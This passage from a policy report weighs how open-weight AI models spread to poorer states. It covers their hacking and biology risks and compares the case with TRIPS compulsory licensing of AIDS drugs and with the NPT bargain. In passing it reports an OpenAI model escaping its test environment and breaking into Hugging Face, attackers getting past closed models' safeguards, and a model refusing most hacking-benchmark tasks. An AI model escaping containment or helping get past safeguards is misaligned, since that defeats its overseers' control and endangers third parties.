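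These numbers depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although poor hosting of the open models may explain part of the difference. By contrast, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's closed Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws.

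Releases also reach people who could never buy the hardware, because they can rent the 64 chips recommended for Kimi K3 for about $6,000 a day. The second step of the argument therefore holds, though hacking capabilities spread with a delay of roughly four to seven months.

### Whether open models have helped attackers

In October 2026 the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

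Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned public fixes for Firefox flaws into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the fix appears in the browser's public code before users receive the update. Anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix has a short time to attack people who can't yet protect themselves.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) points out that an exploit is only one part of a crime, since a Firefox attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website. Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, had argued earlier in the autumn that the alarm over Mythos Preview implied a testable prediction, that an open model of similar ability would cripple society's computer systems. By that reasoning GLM-5.3 should have done so, but little had visibly changed more than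 a month after its release. He concluded that open models of this kind speed up an existing problem rather than create a new one. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) records a similar doubt from the spring, when sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks.

Lambert still largely holds his view but says he is nervous about it after what people called "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. The disclosures do not settle the matter, because defenders also look for flaws and publish what they find. A month or two is also a short period to judge by, since criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims often notice an intrusion late.

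The best-documented AI attacks so far involved closed models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by an American consultancy that sells cyber defence, describes two. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude to carry out a large espionage campaign with little human help. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Closed developers keep records of what their models do, which makes such cases easier to find. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on rented chips leaves no record with its developer, Z.ai, so published cases probably undercount attacks with open models. The tests show that open models can help attackers, but how much extra harm they have done is still unknown.

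### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is more limited and more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed a core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, and so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

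A likely reason is that laboratory work depends on practised hands. Downloading a model does not supply those.

But the trial used models from mid-2025, and open models have since overtaken them. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scored higher in April 2026 than OpenAI's GPT-5 had in August 2025. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on dual-use biology, which is knowledge that is useful in medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was only a few months behind the best closed ones and refused none of the tasks. Tests like this measure what a model knows but don't show whether a novice can use it. A new laboratory trial with 2026 models would be better evidence than either result.

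### What happens after a release

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts and fix weaknesses when someone finds them. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. xAI and Google can repair those models. Z.ai can do nothing about a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's computer, and safeguards built into published weights do not hold against people who want to remove them.

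Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work and gave selected security partners access first, Axios reports. It also added systems to screen risky requests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, nevertheless judged that the model was released without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open models.

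Software updates limit the harm hackers can do with a permanently available open model, because an exploit stops working on a machine once the flaw is fixed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, Fasano and colleagues report. Open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, which gives defenders time to do this work. But that is short for organisations that update their computers once a year, many of them underfunded hospitals and ministries, and old open models remain dangerous to them.

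Biology has no equivalent of a software update, so if a future open model did give novices serious help, that help would not become less useful as defences improved. The inability to recall open models is therefore most worrying in biology, although the evidence of harm is weakest there.

### Criminals and governments

A government that wants to hack its neighbours can already hire skilled people and buy commercial spyware. An open model mostly lets it hack more at lower cost, without a foreign company monitoring its use. Criminal groups may gain more. After GLM-5.2's release, security researchers warned that open models like it make it easier for hackers to automate their attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

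In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task limits the criminal economy, so a private model that helps with many stages of a crime could change it more than one that excels at a single stage. His essay is a forecast and does not document what gangs have done.

A supplier can vet a government before selling it equipment, but vetting doesn't help when the supplier publishes model weights, because anyone can download them. Algeria's ministries want open models for public services, but a release that meets their needs would also be available to a ransomware gang in a country that never requested an open model.

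### Which latecomers could turn access into force

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, offers a way to judge the military risk in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his adoption-capacity theory, how widely a new way of fighting spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies have operated them well. Suicide bombing costs very little, but several younger armed groups adopted it while older ones such as the Provisional IRA did not.

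Published weights make AI cheaper to acquire but do little to help an army organise itself to use it. The army still has to collect its own data and connect its sensors to its commanders. Its officers also have to learn when to act on a machine's advice and when to ignore it, which may be harder in a force that punishes initiative.

On this theory, Israel, Singapore and South Korea are the latecomers best placed to turn AI into military strength, since they have money, engineers and forces that train seriously. The Gulf states can afford almost any system, but buying one does not change how an officer corps works. Most poor states lack both the money and the organisation. Ukraine is unusual because a war for survival forced its army to change quickly and foreign aid covered much of the cost.

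Two documented cases fit the theory. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that reached their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the attack of October 2023.

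Ukrainian developers used small models that run on a drone's own chip, and Israel bought services from American companies. Neither army relied on an open-weight frontier model. The best-known military use of open weights involves China, which is not a latecomer. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. So there is little sign yet that latecomers' demand for open models has made their armies stronger.

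The theory is less reassuring about armed groups. Many are recently formed and have few habits to unlearn, and a free model suits their budgets. They could adopt one faster than most latecomer armies, at least for tasks such as fraud and propaganda that don't need expensive equipment.

### The dangers of restricting access

Restricting access would leave the most capable AI in the hands of American and Chinese companies and the governments that regulate them, which is a danger in itself. Either government could threaten to cut off a smaller state, as US pressure on the Emirati company G42 showed. If AI brings a large military advantage, the two countries could gain power over all others, with nobody able to check it. Mistakes would also spread further because everyone would depend on the same few models.

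Open weights only partly reduce the danger of concentration, because latecomers still depend on Alibaba and its rivals for each new version. Concentration is therefore a better reason to want more countries to be able to build good models than to want more copies of Chinese ones. Concentration does have one advantage for safety, since two governments can agree on a limit more easily than fifty can. But people in the other 190 or so countries may reasonably doubt that those two would consider their interests when setting limits.

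Latecomers are also targets. According to Booz Allen, suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. The strongest defensive tools are available only to a few selected users. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI is first offering GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, because the model could make attacks much worse in the wrong hands. By contrast, a water company in Lusaka could download GLM-5.3 the same day without anyone's approval.

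Hugging Face, an American company, did something like this when it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the OpenAI breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, The Next Web reports, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware crew can. His objection is stronger for poorer latecomers, which have few people to run a defensive model and apply the fixes it suggests. They would gain more from having their national cyber-response teams admitted to a closed developer's trusted programmes, if the developer was willing.

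Refusing latecomers might also send them to less careful suppliers. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 did not refuse any hacking tasks, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although its delay of GLM-5.3 two months later suggests it was becoming more careful. The ransomware gang would have chosen GLM anyway, but a ministry that switched from Claude to GLM would have a model that is easier to misuse, which matters if the ministry lets the public use it.

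## Patents, AIDS drugs and the TRIPS dispute

A government that cannot afford a foreign technology can sometimes let other companies copy it without the owner's consent. The best-documented attempts involve AIDS drugs and began in the late 1990s, just as the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) was making such copying much harder. Governments signed TRIPS in 1994 as part of the deal that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), and poorer members have disputed its terms ever since.

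### What TRIPS required and what it offered

A patent gives an inventor the sole right to make and sell an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing a description of it. Countries once decided for themselves which inventions could be patented. According to Baker, Gleeson and colleagues' *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation* (2025), half the members of the main patent treaty, the Paris Convention, refused patents on medicines, farm technologies or both in the mid-twentieth century. India allowed patents on ways of making a drug but not on the drug itself, so Indian companies could sell copies if they found another way to make them. Countries without a drug industry bought these copies.

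TRIPS took this choice away by requiring every WTO member to grant patents in all fields of technology for at least 20 years and to protect trade secrets. Countries had to accept TRIPS to get the WTO's trade benefits. Igbokwe and Tosato explain in *Access to Medicines and Pharmaceutical Patents* that this hit countries without drug factories hardest, because the treaty obliged the countries that supplied them to grant patents on medicines and stopped factories with a compulsory licence from exporting most of what they made.

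In return, rich countries offered developing ones better access to their markets for farm goods and textiles. TRIPS also gave developing countries more time to comply. Most had until 2000, and those without patents on medicines had until 2005 to introduce them. The least-developed countries, a UN category for the poorest, had until 2006, and WTO members have since extended that deadline to July 2034. A separate exemption lets these countries ignore drug patents until 2033. Most of them publicly invoked it between 2004 and 2009, which reassured foreign suppliers that nobody would sue. The exemption helps a country without drug factories only as long as companies elsewhere can legally make the drug.

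Article 66.2 of TRIPS obliges rich countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed countries, but it does not oblige any company to transfer anything. WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026) reports that rich members presented programmes on patent workshops, cybersecurity, digital health records and fish farming at the annual review of this duty in November 2026. These programmes may be useful, but listing them does not show whether anyone in a poor country can now make something that they could not make before.

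### How a compulsory licence works

Article 31 of TRIPS allows compulsory licences and sets out the procedure:

1. A company or public agency asks to make a particular patented product. The government decides each case separately and may choose its own grounds, such as a high price or a shortage.
2. The applicant first has to ask the patent holder for an ordinary licence on reasonable terms. The government can skip this step in an emergency, for its own non-commercial use, or to correct anti-competitive conduct.
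3. The government fixes what the licence covers and how long it lasts. The patent holder can go on selling its own product.
4. The licensee pays the patent holder "adequate remuneration". TRIPS sets no rate.
5. The licensee makes the product mainly for the home market.
6. The patent holder can ask a court or a higher authority to review the licence and the payment.

The licence only gives permission to use the patent, so the licensee still needs the drug regulator's approval, and the patent holder does not have to explain how it runs its factory.

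Negotiators also left important words undefined, including "abuse" of a patent. Argentina's law counted any anti-competitive practice as abuse, while Brazil's counted a patent holder's failure to use the patent in Brazil. Both were defensible readings of the treaty, but the United States challenged both at the WTO in 2000.

### The fight over AIDS drugs

In 1996, doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with combinations of drugs that kept patients alive. Deaths from AIDS in the United States fell by 47 per cent in a year. The drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient a year, which almost no African health service could pay. An estimated 12 million people with HIV died in Africa during the next decade.

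In 1997, South Africa passed a law that allowed parallel imports, meaning it could buy a company's own product in a country where the company sold it for less. Drug companies sued to block the law in 1998, and the suit eventually involved 39 of them. Eba Nguema (2026), in *Access to Medicines and Intellectual Property*, describes how associations of people with HIV organised demonstrations and the press turned against the companies, which withdrew the suit in 2001. That July, the United States also dropped its WTO case against Brazil.

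The Indian company Cipla had meanwhile offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient a year. The usual price was more than 28 times as high, so manufacturing costs explained little of what patients paid. Cipla could sell its copies because India did not yet grant patents on medicines.

In November 2001 WTO members meeting in Doha adopted a declaration on TRIPS and public health. It confirmed that each government could choose its grounds for a compulsory licence and decide what counted as a national emergency. The declaration created no new law, but it made it safer for governments to use rights they already had. Over the next few years Brazil, Thailand and others used compulsory licences and the threat of them to get cheaper AIDS drugs. South African campaigners used competition law instead, and won a settlement under which drug companies licensed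 generic makers.

The standard treatment now costs under $45 a year in poorer countries, and compulsory licences were only one of several causes of the low price. Foreign donors created a market large enough for generic manufacturers to compete, and about $8.1 billion of international funding now supports more than 30 million people on treatment. Donors matter for the comparison with AI because a country that gains the right to use a technology still has to pay to use it.

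Voluntary licences also became common. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, negotiates with patent holders so that generic companies can make their drugs for poorer countries. It started with HIV and now covers all essential medicines. It has agreed more than 30 licences, but these often exclude upper-middle-income countries, where patent holders hope to charge more. The licence for dolutegravir, the main drug in the standard HIV treatment, excluded Colombia, and its government issued a compulsory licence in 2023. The Pool's terms let generic companies sell in an excluded country once its government has issued a compulsory licence.

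### The export licence that one country used

The Doha declaration did not settle how countries without drug factories could use compulsory licences. Such a country could issue a licence, but no company there could make the drug, and a foreign factory producing under a compulsory licence had to sell mainly in its own country. WTO members waived that limit in 2003 and later wrote the waiver into TRIPS as Article 31bis, which took effect in 2017 and is still the treaty's only amendment.

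Under this system, the importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. The exporting country then issues a licence for that amount, and the manufacturer must package or mark the shipment distinctively and publish the details. Rwanda asked for a combination AIDS drug in 2007, and the Canadian company Apotex supplied it. The process took nearly four years, according to Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, and nobody has completed it since.

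Dunn and colleagues record four other attempts, including paired requests by Bolivia and Canada over a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. All four failed, partly because Canadian law lets the country's regulator assess a drug for export only if it is on an official list, and Canada did not add these drugs in time.

Igbokwe and Tosato find no evidence that pressure from rich governments and drug companies, which campaigners often blame for the system's failure, is a critical obstacle to export licences. They blame the paperwork and, above all, the lack of profit for a generic company that must set up production for one small order and risk a lawsuit. They argue that several countries would need to order together. The four failed attempts fit this explanation, although they are too few to rule out other causes. Dunn and colleagues add that most countries had easier ways to get generics, such as buying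 them from a country where the drug had no patent.

### Permission without know-how

Brazil tested ordinary compulsory licensing in 2007. It was paying Merck $1.59 per patient a day for the AIDS drug efavirenz, while Indian companies charged about $0.45. Merck offered a 30 per cent discount, which would still have left its price more than twice as high as theirs, and the government issued a licence. The licence was useful straight away because the country could import Indian copies, but Brazil's state laboratory took nearly two years to supply the drug. Merck's patent did not contain all the information needed to manufacture it, so Brazilian chemists had to work out a production process themselves.

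COVID-19 vaccines depended even more on know-how. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents, trade secrets and other protections on products for the pandemic. Rich countries with large drug industries resisted. A year after the first vaccines, only about 1 per cent of the 9 billion doses given worldwide had gone to low-income countries. In June 2022 WTO members agreed a much narrower measure that made it easier to license and export patented vaccines. It did not cover treatments or oblige companies to hand over trade secrets. Some WTO members still complain that it came late, and one told the November 2026 meeting that bureaucracy had limited its use.

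Patents may not have been the main obstacle to wider production of mRNA vaccines. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but few manufacturers could make an mRNA vaccine without help. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a programme to spread the technology, with a hub in Cape Town and partners in 14 other low- and middle-income countries. Baker and colleagues report that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna refused to share their know-how with it. Moderna had already taught a new factory in Switzerland within months, which showed that a willing owner could transfer the technology quickly.

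The hub's scientists worked from published information and made their own version of Moderna's vaccine early in 2022. By then the worst of the pandemic had passed. The missing know-how only delayed them, as it had Brazil with efavirenz and China with polysilicon. A delay of a year or two matters less for a drug that patients take for decades than for a vaccine in a pandemic.

COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, had money but no control over supply. It aimed for 2 billion doses in 2021 and got less than half, because the manufacturers decided which orders to fill first. A buyers' alliance for AI chips of the kind proposed at the Internet Governance Forum would face the same problem.

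### How often governments use compulsory licences

Dunn and colleagues found 149 cases between 2001 and 2024 in which a government issued a compulsory licence for a medicine, announced a plan to issue one or received a formal request for one.

| Country group | Cases | Licence issued | No licence | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 43 | 18 | 23 | 2 |
| Developing | 94 | 61 | 26 | 7 |
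| Least-developed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| WTO observers | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 149 | 91 | 49 | 9 |

Governments that threatened to issue a licence but did not issue one won a recorded concession slightly less than half the time. In 23 of these 49 cases, the patent holder had offered a discount, a donation or a voluntary licence. Governments issued licences four times as often as they won such a concession. Many people who work on access to medicines nevertheless believe that a threat is usually enough, and Medicines Law & Policy's *New Database Documents the Power of TRIPS Flexibilities* says that a threat "hardly ever goes without effect". The count leaves out threats that ministers made in private, so the true number of successful threats is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

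Governments have also become more hesitant to issue licences. They did so in 70 per cent of cases from 2001 to 2016 but in only a third of those from 2017 to 2024. A quarter of the later cases are still pending, so the final share may be somewhat higher. The Medicines Patent Pool reduced the need for licences for HIV drugs, and newer requests often concern expensive treatments for cancer or rare diseases, whose patents companies are reluctant to share. High-income countries accounted for 54 per cent of cases from 2015 to 2024, up from 15 per cent in the previous decade. The United States, which has opposed other countries' licences, is one of the most frequent applicants.

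The outcome depended partly on who made the request. Patients' groups and other campaigners made 32 of the requests, and only three led to a licence, although another eight brought a discount or a donation. Campaigners can embarrass a company, but only a government can carry out a threat to override its patent.

Issuing a licence does not guarantee that patients get the drug, and few studies have measured what happened afterwards. Thailand is the usual success story. According to Gopakumar's article *The looming spectre of 'non-violation complaints'*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for such licences, Thailand's licences for seven drugs saved $370 million over five years and allowed it to treat 84,158 more patients. Dunn and colleagues are not neutral either. Some of them work for Medicines Law & Policy, the group that maintains their database, and they want governments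 to use it as a case for reform. But they excluded 23 reported cases that they could not confirm, which suggests they were not only seeking a large total.

Baker and colleagues studied the law in 15 mostly middle-income countries and found that all of them allowed compulsory licences, but none used all the freedom that TRIPS gives. They conclude that a government needs not only a good law but also a capable manufacturer, a large enough market and the resolve to withstand pressure. When Colombia considered a compulsory licence for the cancer drug imatinib in 2016, the United States and Switzerland objected, and the United States even threatened to withdraw from Colombia's peace process.

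### The argument about incentives

Drug companies and the governments that support them reply that cheap copies lead to fewer new drugs. Drugs are expensive to develop, most candidates fail, and rivals can copy the successful ones cheaply. Some WTO members made this case again in November 2026, arguing that strong patents had helped companies develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly and that investors would need the same assurance next time.

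The argument that patents encourage drug development is much stronger for rich markets than for poor ones. Companies developed the early HIV drugs to sell to Americans and Europeans, and sales in Rwanda or Malawi would have added almost nothing to their revenue. A compulsory licence in Malawi therefore reduces that incentive only slightly. Licences in Brazil, Thailand or China cost companies more, and companies also worry that other countries will use the low price as a benchmark. For diseases that mainly affect the poor, such as sleeping sickness, patents offer little incentive because the patients cannot pay a monopoly price.

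Research on the effects of TRIPS has produced better evidence on prices than on innovation. *TRIPS to Where*, a review of studies on drug licensing, reports that stronger patent rules and longer protection of trial data tend to block competition and raise costs. A course of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir could cost as much as $84,000 in countries where it was patented and was expected to cost under $300 where it was not, according to Correa (2018), in *Flexibilities provided by the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*. Correa also points out that fewer new medicines won approval each year after TRIPS took effect, but this is weak evidence against patents because drugs take a decade or more to develop and American approvals later rose to record levels.

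### A truce that lapsed in 2026

A non-violation complaint accuses a government of depriving another country of a benefit that country could reasonably have expected. Unlike most trade complaints, it does not allege that the government broke a rule. For example, a government might cut a tariff as promised and then subsidise its own producers so heavily that imports still cannot compete. Developing countries feared that the United States could use such complaints under TRIPS against legal compulsory licences.

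The negotiators therefore barred non-violation complaints under TRIPS for five years, and WTO ministers kept renewing the ban until their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. There, both this ban and a ban on customs duties for digital products such as downloads lapsed. The United States wanted to make the customs ban permanent, several developing countries refused, and the patent dispute became tied to that one, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute.

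Lawyers disagree about whether governments can file such complaints now that the ban has ended. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium the Status of Non Violation and Situation Complaints* (2026), a paper from an organisation of developing countries, argues that they remain inadmissible until ministers agree by consensus on how they should work. Most WTO members, including the European Union and Japan, take this view. The United States and Switzerland think that governments can now file them. Gervais (2026), in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, agrees but thinks they would be very hard to win. No panel has decided one under TRIPS.

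The lapse will probably matter more in trade negotiations than in formal disputes. Gervais expects governments to use the threat of a complaint as leverage in trade talks. Washington already uses trade deals to change other countries' patent rules. Gopakumar reports that the US agreement with Argentina requires Argentina to repeal limits on what companies can patent. The United States and Switzerland have said that measures covered by a TRIPS exception would be safe from non-violation complaints, but governments cannot be sure that a panel would agree.

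There is no sign that members have restored the ban. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that an October meeting settled nothing. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) found no real progress on any of the WTO's main subjects that autumn, because governments were preoccupied with wars, energy and tariffs.

Supporters of stronger duties to share technology have done little better at the WHO. The Pandemic Agreement, whose text negotiators settled in April 2025, calls for technology transfer on "mutually agreed" terms, so companies can still refuse. Countries are still negotiating an annex under which they would share samples of dangerous germs in exchange for access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. The new deadline is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

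Poorer countries have contested TRIPS for three decades, but they have not left it. India began granting patents on medicines in 2005, as it had promised, even though its drug industry had grown by copying drugs. It also barred patents on minor changes to existing drugs. Countries signed and complied for the trade benefits, but they did not come to see the rules as fair. Amending the treaty did not end the dispute, because the right added by Article 31bis was too cumbersome to use.

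### Could a government license an AI model?

A compulsory licence lets someone use an invention that they already know how to make or can work out how to make. Its value to a latecomer therefore depends on the latecomer's existing knowledge and ability to learn.

| Technology | What a latecomer already has | What a compulsory licence would add |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS drug | The pill, which chemists can analyse, and the published patent | Permission that a competent factory can use |
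| mRNA vaccine | The published patents and genetic sequence | Permission, but not the know-how to produce it |
| Closed AI model | Answers from the developer's server | Nothing that anyone could run |
| Open-weight model whose licence limits commercial use | The weights | Permission for the restricted uses |
| Advanced AI chip | The chip and its patents | Permission that hardly any factory could use |

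OpenAI and Anthropic protect their closed models mainly by keeping the weights secret. Article 31 of TRIPS covers patents, and a company can get a patent without publishing its weights. Even if Kenya issued compulsory licenses for every patent OpenAI holds, it still would not have the weights of OpenAI's closed GPT models.

A government could instead pass a law ordering a developer to hand over its weights. The United States or China could compel its own companies, but a latecomer has no such companies. It would need power over a company whose staff and servers are mostly in another country, and that company could respond by leaving the latecomer's market. TRIPS also requires members to protect trade secrets, so such an order would probably lead to a dispute. WTO members were unwilling to override drug companies' trade secrets even during a pandemic, and they are unlikely to do so for AI.

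The nearest equivalent to analysing a pill to copy it is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. A latecomer's government could decline to punish local companies that do this, but the companies would still need a base model and computing power, and the owner of the better model could close their accounts. Distillation also produces only an imitation, based on how the better model answers the questions it is asked, whereas a generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original.

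Compulsory licensing could help in one narrow case, open-weight models whose newer licences restrict large commercial users. A government could authorise a local bank or telephone company to use such a model anyway. This could work because either company can already download the weights. The legal basis would probably be copyright, not the patent rules in Article 31, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. No government seems to have tried this.

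Compulsory licensing of chip patents would achieve almost nothing for poorer latecomers. Article 31 of TRIPS restricts compulsory licences for semiconductor technology to public non-commercial use and correcting anti-competitive conduct. Even without that restriction, a licensee would need a chip factory, and no poorer latecomer has one that could make an Nvidia H100.

A threat to override a patent depends on having another supplier. Brazil could refuse Merck's discount because Indian companies would sell it efavirenz for less than a third of Merck's original price. AI buyers have a similar choice without issuing any licence, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 and other cheap open models compete with the closed ones. But K3 is a different and somewhat weaker product, so OpenAI can still charge more for work that needs the strongest model. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, latecomers would lose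 this leverage, much as countries without drug factories lost their source of new generics when India began to patent medicines.

A patent pool would suit closed AI models better than compulsory licences, because a developer that joined willingly could provide the weights and technical help as well as permission. Developers have less reason to join than drug companies did, because governments could license the drugs without the companies' consent, but nobody can do the same with the models of a developer such as Anthropic.

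Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, while a generic drug company has to build a factory and buy ingredients. But using a model, like taking AIDS drugs, costs money every day. Donors paid for the pills in the poorest countries, and so far nobody has offered to pay for AI computing on a similar scale.

The strongest reason for caution in comparing AIDS drugs with AI is that they affect people who don't use them differently. HIV treatment protects others, because a patient whose virus is under control does not pass it on through sex. Opponents of cheap AIDS drugs feared, among other things, that patients who missed doses would breed resistant strains of the virus. They also doubted the quality of generics, and the WHO addressed those doubts by testing the products and inspecting the factories. Testing cannot resolve the safety concern about an AI model that is good at hacking, because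 the model is dangerous when it works as designed. A government that forced the release of such a model would gain access for its own ministries but would also endanger people in countries that had no say in the decision.

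## Nuclear and ozone treaties: access in exchange for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 both tie access to restraint. Chinese companies bought their solar production lines without accepting any safety rule, and TRIPS required governments to respect patents but not to use a technology carefully. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to build them in return for help with nuclear energy. Under the Montreal Protocol, poorer countries agreed to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and richer ones later paid for the switch. Nearly every state has joined both treaties. Members of the Montreal Protocol have almost stopped using the chemicals, while members of the NPT have argued for half a century about whether its terms are fair.

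### When a state gains by joining

Nobody can force a state to sign a treaty or to stay in one, so a treaty lasts only if each member prefers staying in to leaving. The economist Scott Barrett modelled such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), and his models suggested that many would achieve little.

The participation condition puts this preference into a formula. For a latecomer state that wants a technology, it is:

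I + T − C ≥ O

I is the value of the technology the state can get as a member. T is what other members give it for joining, such as money or training. C is the cost of following the rules, including what the state gives up. O is the value of the technology it can get outside the treaty.

The formula leaves out the treaty's benefit to everyone. If other countries repair the ozone layer, people in a country that never signed also get fewer skin cancers, so a state gets almost the same benefit whether or not it joins. A state can therefore want a treaty to succeed and still leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

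In an invented example that illustrates the condition, a country can get technology worth $10 million a year as a member, and following the rules costs it $3 million a year. Suppliers sell almost as much to outsiders, so the country can get technology worth $9 million a year without joining.

| Situation | Inside (I + T − C) | Outside (O) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty and no payment | 10 + 0 − 3 = 7 | 9 | Stays out |
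| Members refuse to trade with outsiders | 10 + 0 − 3 = 7 | 6 | Joins |
| Members trade with outsiders but pay the country 2 to join | 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 | 9 | Joins, barely |
| Members refuse to trade, but a large supplier outside the treaty sells to the country | 10 + 0 − 3 = 7 | 8 | Stays out |
| Members refuse to trade and pay 1, and the outside supplier still sells | 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 | 8 | Joins, barely |

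How much a refusal to trade hurts depends on how many countries have joined. Let s be the share of the world market that members hold, and suppose that O = 9 − 5s. Without a payment, the country joins once members hold 40 per cent of the market, because 9 − 5 × 0.4 = 7. A payment of 1 lowers that threshold to 20 per cent. Each new member raises s and makes staying out less attractive for the rest. (The table assumes that members hold 60 per cent of the market, or 20 per cent when the large supplier is outside.)

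Payments cost members money every year, while a threat to refuse trade costs them nothing if it works, because they never have to carry it out. But outsiders have to believe the threat, and Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that harsher punishments are less believable because they also hurt the countries that impose them. He adds that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good, because those cases need harsh punishments.

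Barrett also argues that a treaty that can keep its members will have little trouble making them comply. The worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider, so a penalty that deters leaving should also deter cheating. This works only if the other members discover the cheating.

Trade penalties can also fail. Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated a climate treaty whose members threatened free riders with an embargo (*Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*). Depending on how much the countries differed, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.

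The condition is better for judging which way a change will push a government than for predicting its decision. Prestige, alliances and a nuclear deterrent often matter more to a state than trade, and nobody can reliably estimate how much they are worth to it.

### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons use much of the same technology. Reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from used fuel. A plant that enriches uranium slightly for a power station can enrich it much further for a bomb. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries share the peaceful uses under international supervision, a plan that became known as Atoms for Peace. Nephew and Bowen (2025) write in *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age* that he hoped to avoid a world of many nuclear-armed states. The plan led to the International Atomic Energy Agency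 (IAEA), founded in 1957, which both promotes nuclear energy and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons.

Four articles of the NPT contain most of the bargain:

- **Article II:** States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them.
- **Article III:** These states accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and accounting for nuclear material. Members may sell nuclear material and equipment to them only under safeguards.
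- **Article IV:** All members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and agree to share equipment, materials and information.
- **Article VI:** All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The Center on Global Energy Policy (2020), at Columbia University, calls the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a bargain between "haves" and "have nots". The haves are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear bomb before 1967. The have-nots made precise promises that inspectors check, while the haves promised to disarm with no deadline and no inspections.

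Most countries lost little by forgoing the bomb (C was small), because they had never planned to build one. Many also had the protection of an alliance with the United States or the Soviet Union. These two facts probably explain more of the treaty's wide membership than the offer of reactors does, because in the treaty's early years countries outside it could buy reactors too.

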